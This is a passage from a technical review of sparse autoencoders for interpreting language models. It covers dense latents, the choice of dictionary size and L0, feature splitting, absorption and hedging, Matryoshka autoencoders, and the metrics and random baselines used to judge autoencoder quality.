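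This test can give the opposite result. Nanda's rare latents re-formed around a new direction after losing the old one, as one would expect of a training artefact. So the experiment is good evidence that something in Gemma's activations causes dense latents. It is weaker evidence that the latents are meaningful, because an autoencoder would also learn dense latents for any high-variance direction, meaningful or not. A control that removed an equal amount of variance would distinguish these possibilities better than one that removed an equal number of latents.

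The workshop paper reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points agreed on the dense subspace but not on the individual latents within it. The subspace may therefore be real even when a single dense latent is an arbitrary direction inside it.

### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues next sorted the dense latents of published JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B into six types, using an automatic test for each.

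| Type | What it follows | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text position throughout |
| Context-binding | Which of a document's topics is current | Over 75% of changes under steering go the right way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions that barely affect the logits | Over 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in the ten weakest such directions | Last layers |
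| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction with the most variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | One pair in many layers |

Some of these signals could hardly be sparse, because every token has a position and much of ordinary text consists of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

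The nullspace type has the clearest mechanism. The matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits maps certain directions to almost zero. Writing in one of these directions still lengthens the stream, so the rescaling before the logits shrinks everything else in it. Doubling the stream's length in this way would halve every logit difference, so a difference of 4 (odds of about 55 to 1) would become 2 (about 7 to 1). The model would be less confident, but its top answer would stay the same.

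Sun and colleagues tested this by ablating such directions. Removing one pair made the predictions noticeably more confident, and the effect shrank a lot when they held the rescaling fixed. Ablating some other nullspace latents had hardly any effect, so the explanation doesn't apply to all nullspace latents.

The context-binding type is more speculative. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a second language model which side of the pair the generated text resembled. The second model answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the comparison examples came from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents.

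They suggest that the direction works like a register that holds whatever topic is current. They acknowledge that it could instead represent one abstract property that nobody has named. Running the same comparison on ordinary sparse latents would show how much of the rise comes just from judging across documents.

At layer 25, nullspace latents made up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents 20%. Only 21 of the 114 alphabet latents were dense. The one for "R", for example, fired on 16% of tokens. These figures imply that a little over 100 of the 16,384 latents were dense, and that on average at least ten of these were active per token.

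Across all layers, the six types cover less than half of the dense latents. Even that share overstates how many are explained, because we can know that a pair follows the first principal component without knowing what the component represents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their title is therefore too strong for dense latents in general, though it fits several of the types well.

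### Penalties and filters

An ordinary L0 penalty doesn't discourage dense latents in particular. Since L0 is the sum of the frequencies, one latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds as much to it as 40 latents that fire on 1% each. A penalty against dense latents has to grow faster than the frequency. For illustration, the penalty

$$\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{0.1}\right)$$

comes to 2.0 for the single latent and 0.44 for the 40 rare ones.

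In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the sparsity penalty of JumpReLU autoencoders for this purpose and compared reconstruction at a fixed L0. Any such penalty has some built-in loss of reconstruction, because restricting how the firings are distributed cannot improve the best autoencoder possible at a given L0, although imperfect training might hide the difference.

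A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that dense latents might span a real dense subspace. The penalty on high-frequency latents could then split them into rarer latents that score better on interpretability but are further from the model's own features. For example, it might replace a latent for position in the text with forty latents that each cover a short stretch. These would be sparse and easy to label, but they would hide the fact that the model represents position with a single direction. Sun and colleagues make a similar criticism of the penalty.

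Replacing the L0 penalty with L1 might also remove the dense latents. In a comment on *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, one of the developers of JumpReLU guessed that it would, but had not checked. The developer did report that L1 gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

The alternative is to train normally and delete dense latents afterwards. In an early test on an autoencoder with 8,192 latents, deleting the 2,041 that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens brought L0 to just under 40. Those latents had accounted for at least two thirds of all firings. After the deletion, the squared error was higher than that of a 32,768-latent autoencoder with the same L0. But the language model's predictions were slightly better when the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations than when the larger one's did.

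So the deleted latents may have reduced the squared error more than they improved the model's predictions. Nullspace latents would have this effect, because they reconstruct a large part of the residual stream that has little direct effect on the next token. The test covered only one layer and an unusually dense autoencoder, so the result may not hold for the hundred or so dense latents in Gemma's last layer.

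### What to check before discarding a latent

Deleting a latent that never fired on a dataset changes nothing on that dataset, but the latent might have fired on other data.

- Count firings over a longer sample. A latent with a frequency of $3/N$ has only a 5% chance of staying silent for $N$ tokens, so 10 million silent tokens rule out little more than frequencies above one in 3.3 million.
- Include the kind of text on which the autoencoder will be used. A latent that is silent on English web pages may fire on code or Korean.
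- Look at the highest value the latent reaches before the ReLU. If it comes close to zero on related inputs, it may be a rare latent, whereas one that stays far below zero on everything is probably dead.
- If many latents fire extremely rarely, compare their encoder directions. Thousands of near-copies are likely to be the artefact that Nanda found.

Dense latents need different checks, because deleting one changes the reconstruction on a large share of tokens.

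- Search for an opposite partner, and if there is one, treat the pair as a single quantity that can be positive or negative. Half of a pair often looks meaningless by itself.
- Compare the latent with the token's position, the part of speech, the first letter of the next token and the model's confidence. These comparisons need only saved activations and outputs.
- Ablate the pair together and measure the change in the model's predictions. A dense latent can have a large average value, so replace it with its mean instead of zero.
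- Train a second autoencoder from another random start. If the subspace returns but the latent doesn't, interpret the subspace.
- If the latent is merely in the way, hide it from the list of latents to interpret but leave it in the reconstruction. The sparse latents learned their values alongside it, and they may reconstruct the activation badly without it.

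## How many latents to train and how many to let fire at once

Dictionary size and L0 determine how often the average latent fires, and they affect what the latents represent. An autoencoder with too few latents, or too few active at once, tends to blend features, while a very large one tends to split them. Either problem can occur even when reconstruction error is low.

### What extra latents buy

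Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped falling, then fitted a formula for the normalised error with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The part containing $n$ shrinks as the dictionary grows. The rest is a floor that depends only on $k$. For example, the formula gives these errors:

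| Latents | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

When $k = 32$ latents fire at once, doubling the dictionary cuts the part of the error above the floor by only 11%. With 1.0 million latents, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers the error more than making the dictionary 16 times larger.

The floor could come from unstructured noise, which Gao and colleagues suspect is present in the activations. Error on random Gaussian data scaled as size to the power of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 on GPT-2 small's activations, so noise would produce a nearly flat curve. Shi and colleagues' superposition survey cites a separate fit for Gemma 2 9B with a similar floor, 0.186.

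The floor can't be a hard limit, though. The formula gives a floor of 0.27 at $k = 1$, but an autoencoder with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct each one perfectly with only that latent active. Gao and colleagues use this case for a different purpose, to point out that we would learn nothing from such an autoencoder even though it would have almost no error.

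Larger dictionaries also need more data. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so doubling the dictionary took about 1.6 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about twice as much compute to process, so total compute roughly triples. At a fixed $k$, larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

The main reason to train more latents is to find rare concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that a larger autoencoder had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. As a simple model of how size and rarity might be related, suppose training assigns the $n$ latents to the $n$ most common concepts, and the concept ranked $r$ occurs on a share $c/r$ of tokens, as is roughly true of words. The rarest concept with its own latent then has a frequency of $c/n$, so a concept half as common needs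 a dictionary twice as large. Real dictionaries will do worse, because some latents die and others go to concepts that a smaller dictionary already covered.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger autoencoder, it split into three latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

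Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar pair of latents in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a classifier on one latent, then two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases on which the latent fires. Splits were more common at low L0. They don't regard splitting as a serious problem, because the pieces are still easy to recognise.

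A split doesn't prove that the model makes the same distinction. The survey by Shi and colleagues describes a test on synthetic data with only two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two, so splitting can lower the loss even when the data has no finer features to find.

Large dictionaries can also combine separate concepts into single latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, the autoencoder can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and only one needs to be active. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer shows that the model represents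 colour and shape separately.

### Absorption

Absorption is a less visible failure, in which a general latent stays silent on some inputs because a more specific latent does its work. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction $p$ and the word "short" has the direction $c$, at right angles to $p$ and also of length one. The activation is $p$ on other words beginning with S, and $p + c$ on "short". The survey by Shi and colleagues considers two latents that depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

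- The general latent reads $p - \delta c$ and writes $p$.
- The specific latent reads $c$ and writes $c + \delta p$.

On "short", the general latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the specific one has the value 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. But the two values add up to $2 - \delta$, so the L1 penalty is smallest at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent doesn't fire on "short" at all. L0 falls too, from 2 to 1 on that word. This example lets the specific latent's decoder column grow longer than one. If its length is fixed, as is usual, the sum of the values still falls from 2 to 1.41, so the incentive remains.

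Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found this case in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on most tokens beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier used to recognise an initial S, about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the S direction from the latent, ablating it had no significant effect.

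That is good causal evidence for one latent. In a broader test on hundreds of published autoencoders, absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, with average rates of up to about 35%. The test covers only first letters, and the rates depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand. They expect the test to undercount absorption, because it requires the general latent not to fire at all and a single other latent to dominate.

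Someone who reads only the texts on which a latent fires will not notice absorption. Every example of the S latent firing would look right, and "short" would be missing from them.

### Hedging

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few latents blends correlated features together, a problem the paper calls hedging.

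In their simplest experiment, an autoencoder with a single latent had to reconstruct two features at right angles. Feature 1 was present on 25% of inputs. Feature 2 was present on a fifth of those and never alone. Ideally the latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2. If a latent reads and writes the same direction $l$, of length one, its expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - \mathbb{E}(l \cdot x)^2$$

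Pointing $l$ exactly at feature 1 gives an error of 0.050. The best direction includes about 0.24 units of feature 2 for every unit of feature 1, and lowers the error to 0.038. The trained latent had nearly the same mixture, with a ratio of about a quarter.

When the two features tended to exclude each other, the latent took on a negative amount of feature 2. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help in either case, because blending doesn't make the latent fire more often. The stronger penalty did help when the features were positively correlated but feature 2 could also occur alone.

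To look for hedging in a language model, they added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose some of what the new latents now represent. The old decoder directions did move more along the new ones than along random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this effect was far larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. In one case, the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

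| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Several narrow latents replace a broad one | A general latent is silent where a specific one fires | One latent blends several features |
| Dictionary size that makes it worse | Larger | Larger | Smaller |
| Main cause | Spare latents and pressure for sparsity | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure to reconstruct with too few latents |
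| Relation between features | None needed | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |

Shi and colleagues point out in their survey that a language model may itself merge correlated features, in which case a blended latent describes the model accurately.

### No size gives the definitive list

Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would converge on the model's real features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that don't break down further. They tested whether larger dictionaries converge on such a set, mainly using autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

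To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Adding latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to lower the smaller autoencoder's error. Adding latents with close counterparts tended to raise it, because the autoencoder then counted the same information twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder's error was 0.77 higher than the larger one's where this latent fired and 0.48 higher where it did not.

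Next they tested whether latents break down further by training a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

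There is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence that large ones consist of compounds. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and it analysed the autoencoder's weights, not the language model's behaviour. The "Einstein" latent may well share directions with "scientist" and "Germany" and still be a unit the model uses.

Latents were more consistent between autoencoders of the same size. When Leask and colleagues trained two autoencoders with 3,072 latents from different random starts, 94% of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other. Size therefore seems to matter more than the random start, at least for autoencoders this small. They advise trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task, but concede that their methods don't identify that size.

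### Several sizes in one autoencoder

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, avoids choosing a single size. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines it, the first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

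$$\sum_{m} \beta_m\,\|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

with every weight $\beta_m$ equal to 1 in the standard version.

This discourages absorption. If the smallest dictionary has room for a "starts with S" latent but not a "short" latent, the general latent has to fire on "short", or the smallest reconstruction would lose the initial S. In a benchmark of more than 200 autoencoders described in the survey by Shi and colleagues, growing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka.

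The drawback is hedging, because the inner dictionaries are small autoencoders. In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so they tried to cancel one against the other by adjusting $\beta_m$. On synthetic data with one general and three specific features, giving the inner level a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect latents. A much larger weight caused hedging, and a weight of zero caused absorption.

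They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with nested sizes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. Making each level's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger level gave better results than either a standard Matryoshka or an ordinary autoencoder on three measures, including how well a few latents could identify a named concept. Results on a fourth measure were better with higher inner weights, and they couldn't explain why. One set of weights can't balance every pair of features, because the right balance depends on how often each pair occurs together.

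Nesting doesn't settle the question of canonical units either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or at different L0s. The experimenter also chooses the nested sizes, so the resulting hierarchy isn't evidence that the model has one.

### What happens when L0 is too low

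*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an autoencoder trained below it learns the wrong features even if it has enough latents. Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat any low value of L0 as acceptable.

Their smallest experiment used five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average, a number they call the true L0. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features. When they started an autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0. With a correlation of −0.4 this component was negative, and with no correlation the features didn't mix.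 Below an L0 of about 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features.

The reason is similar to hedging. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both present, with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but only latent $i$ may fire. If training tilts latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$, the squared error becomes

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2} \approx m_j^2 - 2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$$

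On other inputs, where feature $j$ is absent or its own latent also fires, the tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. If the tilt is small enough, it reduces the error elsewhere by more than this, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low.

This proof applies to autoencoders without offset vectors, and it predicts positive mixing between any two features that occur together. It doesn't explain why uncorrelated features stayed separate in the experiment, or why negatively correlated ones mixed with a minus sign. The offset probably accounts for both, because it can supply the average amount of feature $j$. Latent $i$ then only has to correct for feature $j$ being more or less common than usual when latent $i$ fires.

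A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. The firing probabilities in the paper add up to about 9.9, so one of the figures is probably slightly off. Autoencoders with 50 latents learned every feature at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were the worst.

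Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an autoencoder from the true features and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder, whose latents were wrong. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error at equal L0 would reject the correct one.

Raising L0 later in training may not fix latents that went wrong when it was too low. They started one autoencoder at an L0 of 2 and another at 20, moved both steadily to 11 over 25,000 steps, and trained them there for another 5,000. The one that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents. They suggest that training at a low L0 optimises mixtures of features for low error, which makes the solution hard to leave. Training doesn't reward mixtures in the same way when L0 is too high. They didn't test whether much longer training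 at 11 would have fixed the latents, but starting high is an easy precaution.

### Estimating the right L0

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. For a dictionary of $h$ latents with decoder directions $d_i$, they average the size of the cosine similarity over all pairs:

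$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

For example, if two latents at right angles each take on 0.2 of a third direction, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.04. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B overlap by about 0.017 on average, so mixing of this size is detectable if it affects many pairs. In the experiment with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0.

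They next trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0s, and compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with performance on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks. In each task, a simple classifier detects a named concept from a few latents, here 16. In Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0s and rose sharply only at low values. In both models, the sharp rise began just below an L0 of about 200, and probing worked best around the same L0.

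The measure is therefore better at showing that L0 is too low than at finding the best value, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. They recommend using it with probing where labelled data exist. The measure may be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where such data are often missing. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$, which worked on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

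### Do most autoencoders have too low an L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that they do. The argument has five steps:

1. An activation in a language model is a sum of feature directions, and some average number of them is active on each token.
2. An autoencoder whose L0 is below that number mixes correlated features.
3. Nearly all features of language are correlated with others, positively or negatively.
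4. In Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ and sparse probing both point to an L0 of about 200 to 250.
5. Most published autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

Step 2 has the best support, with both a proof and controlled experiments. Step 3 is hard to dispute, since a text about French poetry is less likely than average to mention Harry Potter. Step 5 is a simple count, but it covers autoencoders of many sizes for many models. The estimate in step 4 comes from a few layers of one small model.

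Step 1 is less certain. Some features, such as the circles found for days and months, may not be single directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited their study to features that are. Even for linear features, the number active depends on what counts as a feature. On the token "Canada", the model might represent a country, North America, a noun and an initial C, and the list has no obvious end.

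A single L0 may not suit every latent in a dictionary. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma, the latents' overlaps with typical activations formed a narrower peak around zero than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group of overlaps was very large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU's separate threshold for each latent may help, since JumpReLU autoencoders did better than BatchTopK ones at high L0. Their $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 250 to 300.

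The main dispute should be over step 4, because other measures favour other values:

- In the same model, the absorption study by Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Lower values gave latents that missed many cases, and higher values gave latents that fired on wrong ones. They warn against reading these ranges as optimal, since the results varied by letter.
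- In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that raising $k$ first improved and then worsened how well the best single latent identified a known concept. But it was easier to explain latents by simple patterns of tokens when fewer were active.
- The survey by Shi and colleagues reports that on synthetic data with known features, the L0 that best recovers the features' directions differs from the L0 at which latents fire at the right times.

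The synthetic result casts the most doubt on the idea of one correct L0, because even with known features, the best L0 depends on what the experimenter wants to recover.

Evidence from image models also seems to favour low values of $k$. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on three image models. As $k$ rose from 32 to 128, the images that activated a given latent became less alike in all three models. The share of a latent's images that belonged to its most common class also fell, from 24.4% to 6.5% in one model.

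But much of that fall in class purity follows from how often the latents fire. At $k = 32$, the average latent fires on one image in 256. ImageNet has 1,000 equally common classes, so at most 25.6% of that latent's images can come from one class. At $k = 128$, it fires on one image in 64, and the limit is 6.4%. The measured values almost equal these limits. A latent that fires more often has to cover more varied images, whether or not it mixes unrelated features.

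Sparse probing may have the opposite bias. With more latents active, the 16 that the classifier uses may together carry more information about the concept, even if no single latent is purer. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because probing agrees with $c_{\text{dec}}$, which uses no labels. But $c_{\text{dec}}$ is also biased, because it favors dictionaries whose directions are far apart. If the model represents "cat" and "dog" with similar directions, a correct dictionary should contain similar directions too.

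There is a good case that an L0 of 10 or 20 distorts the latents in a model like Gemma 2 2B. The case against 50 to 100 is weaker because it depends on which measure you trust. The right L0 also doesn't guarantee good latents, since autoencoders can still miss most of the true features in larger synthetic tests.

### Choosing the two together

The best L0 depends on the dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on their 50 features, they got the best latents at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11, because that is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. The latents still showed hedging at that L0 because the dictionary was too small. An L0 that suits 16,000 latents may therefore be too low for a million.

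Researchers often keep L0 fixed as they enlarge the dictionary. This makes absorption more likely, since absorption increases with both dictionary size and sparsity, and it wastes some of the benefit of the extra latents. In Gao and colleagues' formula, going from 131,072 to 16.8 million latents cuts the error above the floor by 55% at $k = 32$ and by 66% at $k = 128$. But L0 has to stay well below the number of dimensions in the activation, or many latents become dense.

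Since no pair of values is best for everything, the purpose has to decide:

- To find a rare concept, use a large dictionary. Training on text where the concept is more common should also help, because it reduces the size needed.
- To detect every case of a general concept, absorption is the main danger. A smaller or Matryoshka dictionary should miss fewer cases, and comparing its latent with a classifier trained on labelled examples will reveal the ones it still misses.
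- To steer the model by activating a latent, mixing matters most, since the intervention also pushes the model towards every other feature in the blend. Start training with a high L0 and stop lowering it before $c_{\text{dec}}$ begins to rise sharply.
- To give people a list of latents that are easy to label, a large dictionary with a low L0 works well. The labels will look cleaner than the latents are, because a few typical examples show neither the cases that a latent misses nor the small amounts of other features mixed into it.

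## How to judge whether a sparse autoencoder is good

Researchers settle the dictionary size, the L0 and the remedy for dead latents by comparing scores. With the model's true features unknown, all of these scores are indirect. The usual ones are:

- Explained variance measures only reconstruction.
- Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.
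- Automated interpretability measures how well a short description predicts when a latent fires.
- Sparse probing measures how well one latent, or a few, can identify a named concept.
- Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave related facts alone.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues describe typical versions of the last three in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For interpretability, a language model reads up to 15 passages on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a description of the latent. A second model uses the description to guess which of 100 other passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so random guessing scores 0.5. Because the other half are random passages, a description can be far too broad and still score well. For a latent that fires only on tennis, "sport" would do nearly as well as "tennis", because few random passages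 are about other sports.

In sparse probing, the experimenter gives a classifier the latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without a concept. Random guessing scores 0.5.

The editing test, called RAVEL, might take a prompt about Paris and replace some latents' values with those from a prompt about Tokyo. A trained mask selects which latents to replace. If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the target fact and one for preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it should score 0.5.

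### Loss recovered depends on an ablation

Loss recovered compares three losses:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss with the whole activation ablated. The result depends on whether the ablation replaces the activation with zeros or with its mean.

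Suppose the model's loss is 3.0. Zero ablation raises it to 12 and mean ablation to 6.

| Loss with the SAE inserted | Recovered, zero baseline | Recovered, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 96.7% | 90% |
| 3.6 | 93.3% | 80% |

The first autoencoder increases the loss by the same amount in both columns, but the missing share is three times as large with the mean baseline. The zero baseline's loss of 12 is also worse than the 10.8 that a model would get by giving equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens. Part of the autoencoder's score with the zero baseline therefore comes from beating a model that is worse than random guessing.

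The choice of baseline can't change which of two autoencoders scores higher on the same layer and text, because the score falls linearly as $L_{\text{SAE}}$ rises. But it can make comparisons across layers or models misleading. If zeroing another layer raised the loss only to 5, the same increase of 0.3 would give a score of 85% instead of 96.7%. The raw increase in loss is easier to interpret. An increase of 0.3 means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 26%.

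### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error

A similar choice comes up when an experimenter patches or ablates a latent. The activation is the reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$. If latent $i$ writes in direction $d_i$ and the experimenter changes its value from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, the new activation can be either of these:

$$\text{error dropped: } \hat{x} + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i \qquad \text{error kept: } x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

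If the autoencoder's reconstruction error is kept, the edit to the latent is the only change to the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) ablates latents this way, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds steering vectors this way.

Dropping the error raises the loss even before any latent is ablated, so an ablation done without the error should be compared with the unedited reconstruction, not the intact model. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 and the unedited reconstruction has a loss of 3.3. If ablating a latent in the reconstruction gives a loss of 3.36, the ablation added 0.06 and the missing error added 0.30. Ablating the same latent with the error kept raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.05. The 0.06 is still an imperfect measure, because the missing error had already put the model in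 an unusual state.

Keeping the reconstruction error also has a drawback. The error may contain part of the concept, so an ablation can look weak because the autoencoder missed that part. Someone who claims that a set of latents fully accounts for a behaviour should drop the error, or at least patch it separately as an extra latent. If patching every latent has an effect of 0.6 and patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, the latents alone account for only part of the effect.

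### Random baselines

A score is more informative if we know what a bad autoencoder would get. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders and three kinds with partly random weights:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent writes in a random direction that training cannot change.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
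- In the frozen encoder, each latent reads a random direction. Training sets only its threshold and the direction it writes.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. The reported results look bad for ordinary training: 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But these figures take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did that well on all of them. These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160:

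| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder did best on editing but was well behind on probing with five latents. Probing favored the frozen decoder, which scored close to doing nothing on editing. Across all 30 comparisons, covering two designs and three layers in two models, the trained autoencoder was significantly better on explained variance every time, on one-latent probing 21 times and on editing 20 times.

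Both decoder baselines are also only partly random, because their encoders are fully trained. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and interpretability and probing depend only on that, so random decoder directions are a weak control for those two tests. The frozen encoder is the better control, and with it, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

The soft-frozen decoder's limit of 0.8 still lets latents partly align with features. A random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature, and a latent that starts at right angles can turn until its similarity with the feature is 0.6, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature, which rules out a perfect match but not this partial one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which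 still allows a similarity of 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the one-latent probing score to 0.64, although explained variance dropped to 0.69.

The editing results from the other two layers are weak evidence either way. Trained autoencoders scored 0.51 to 0.53 there and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52, so hardly any of them beat an edit that does nothing.

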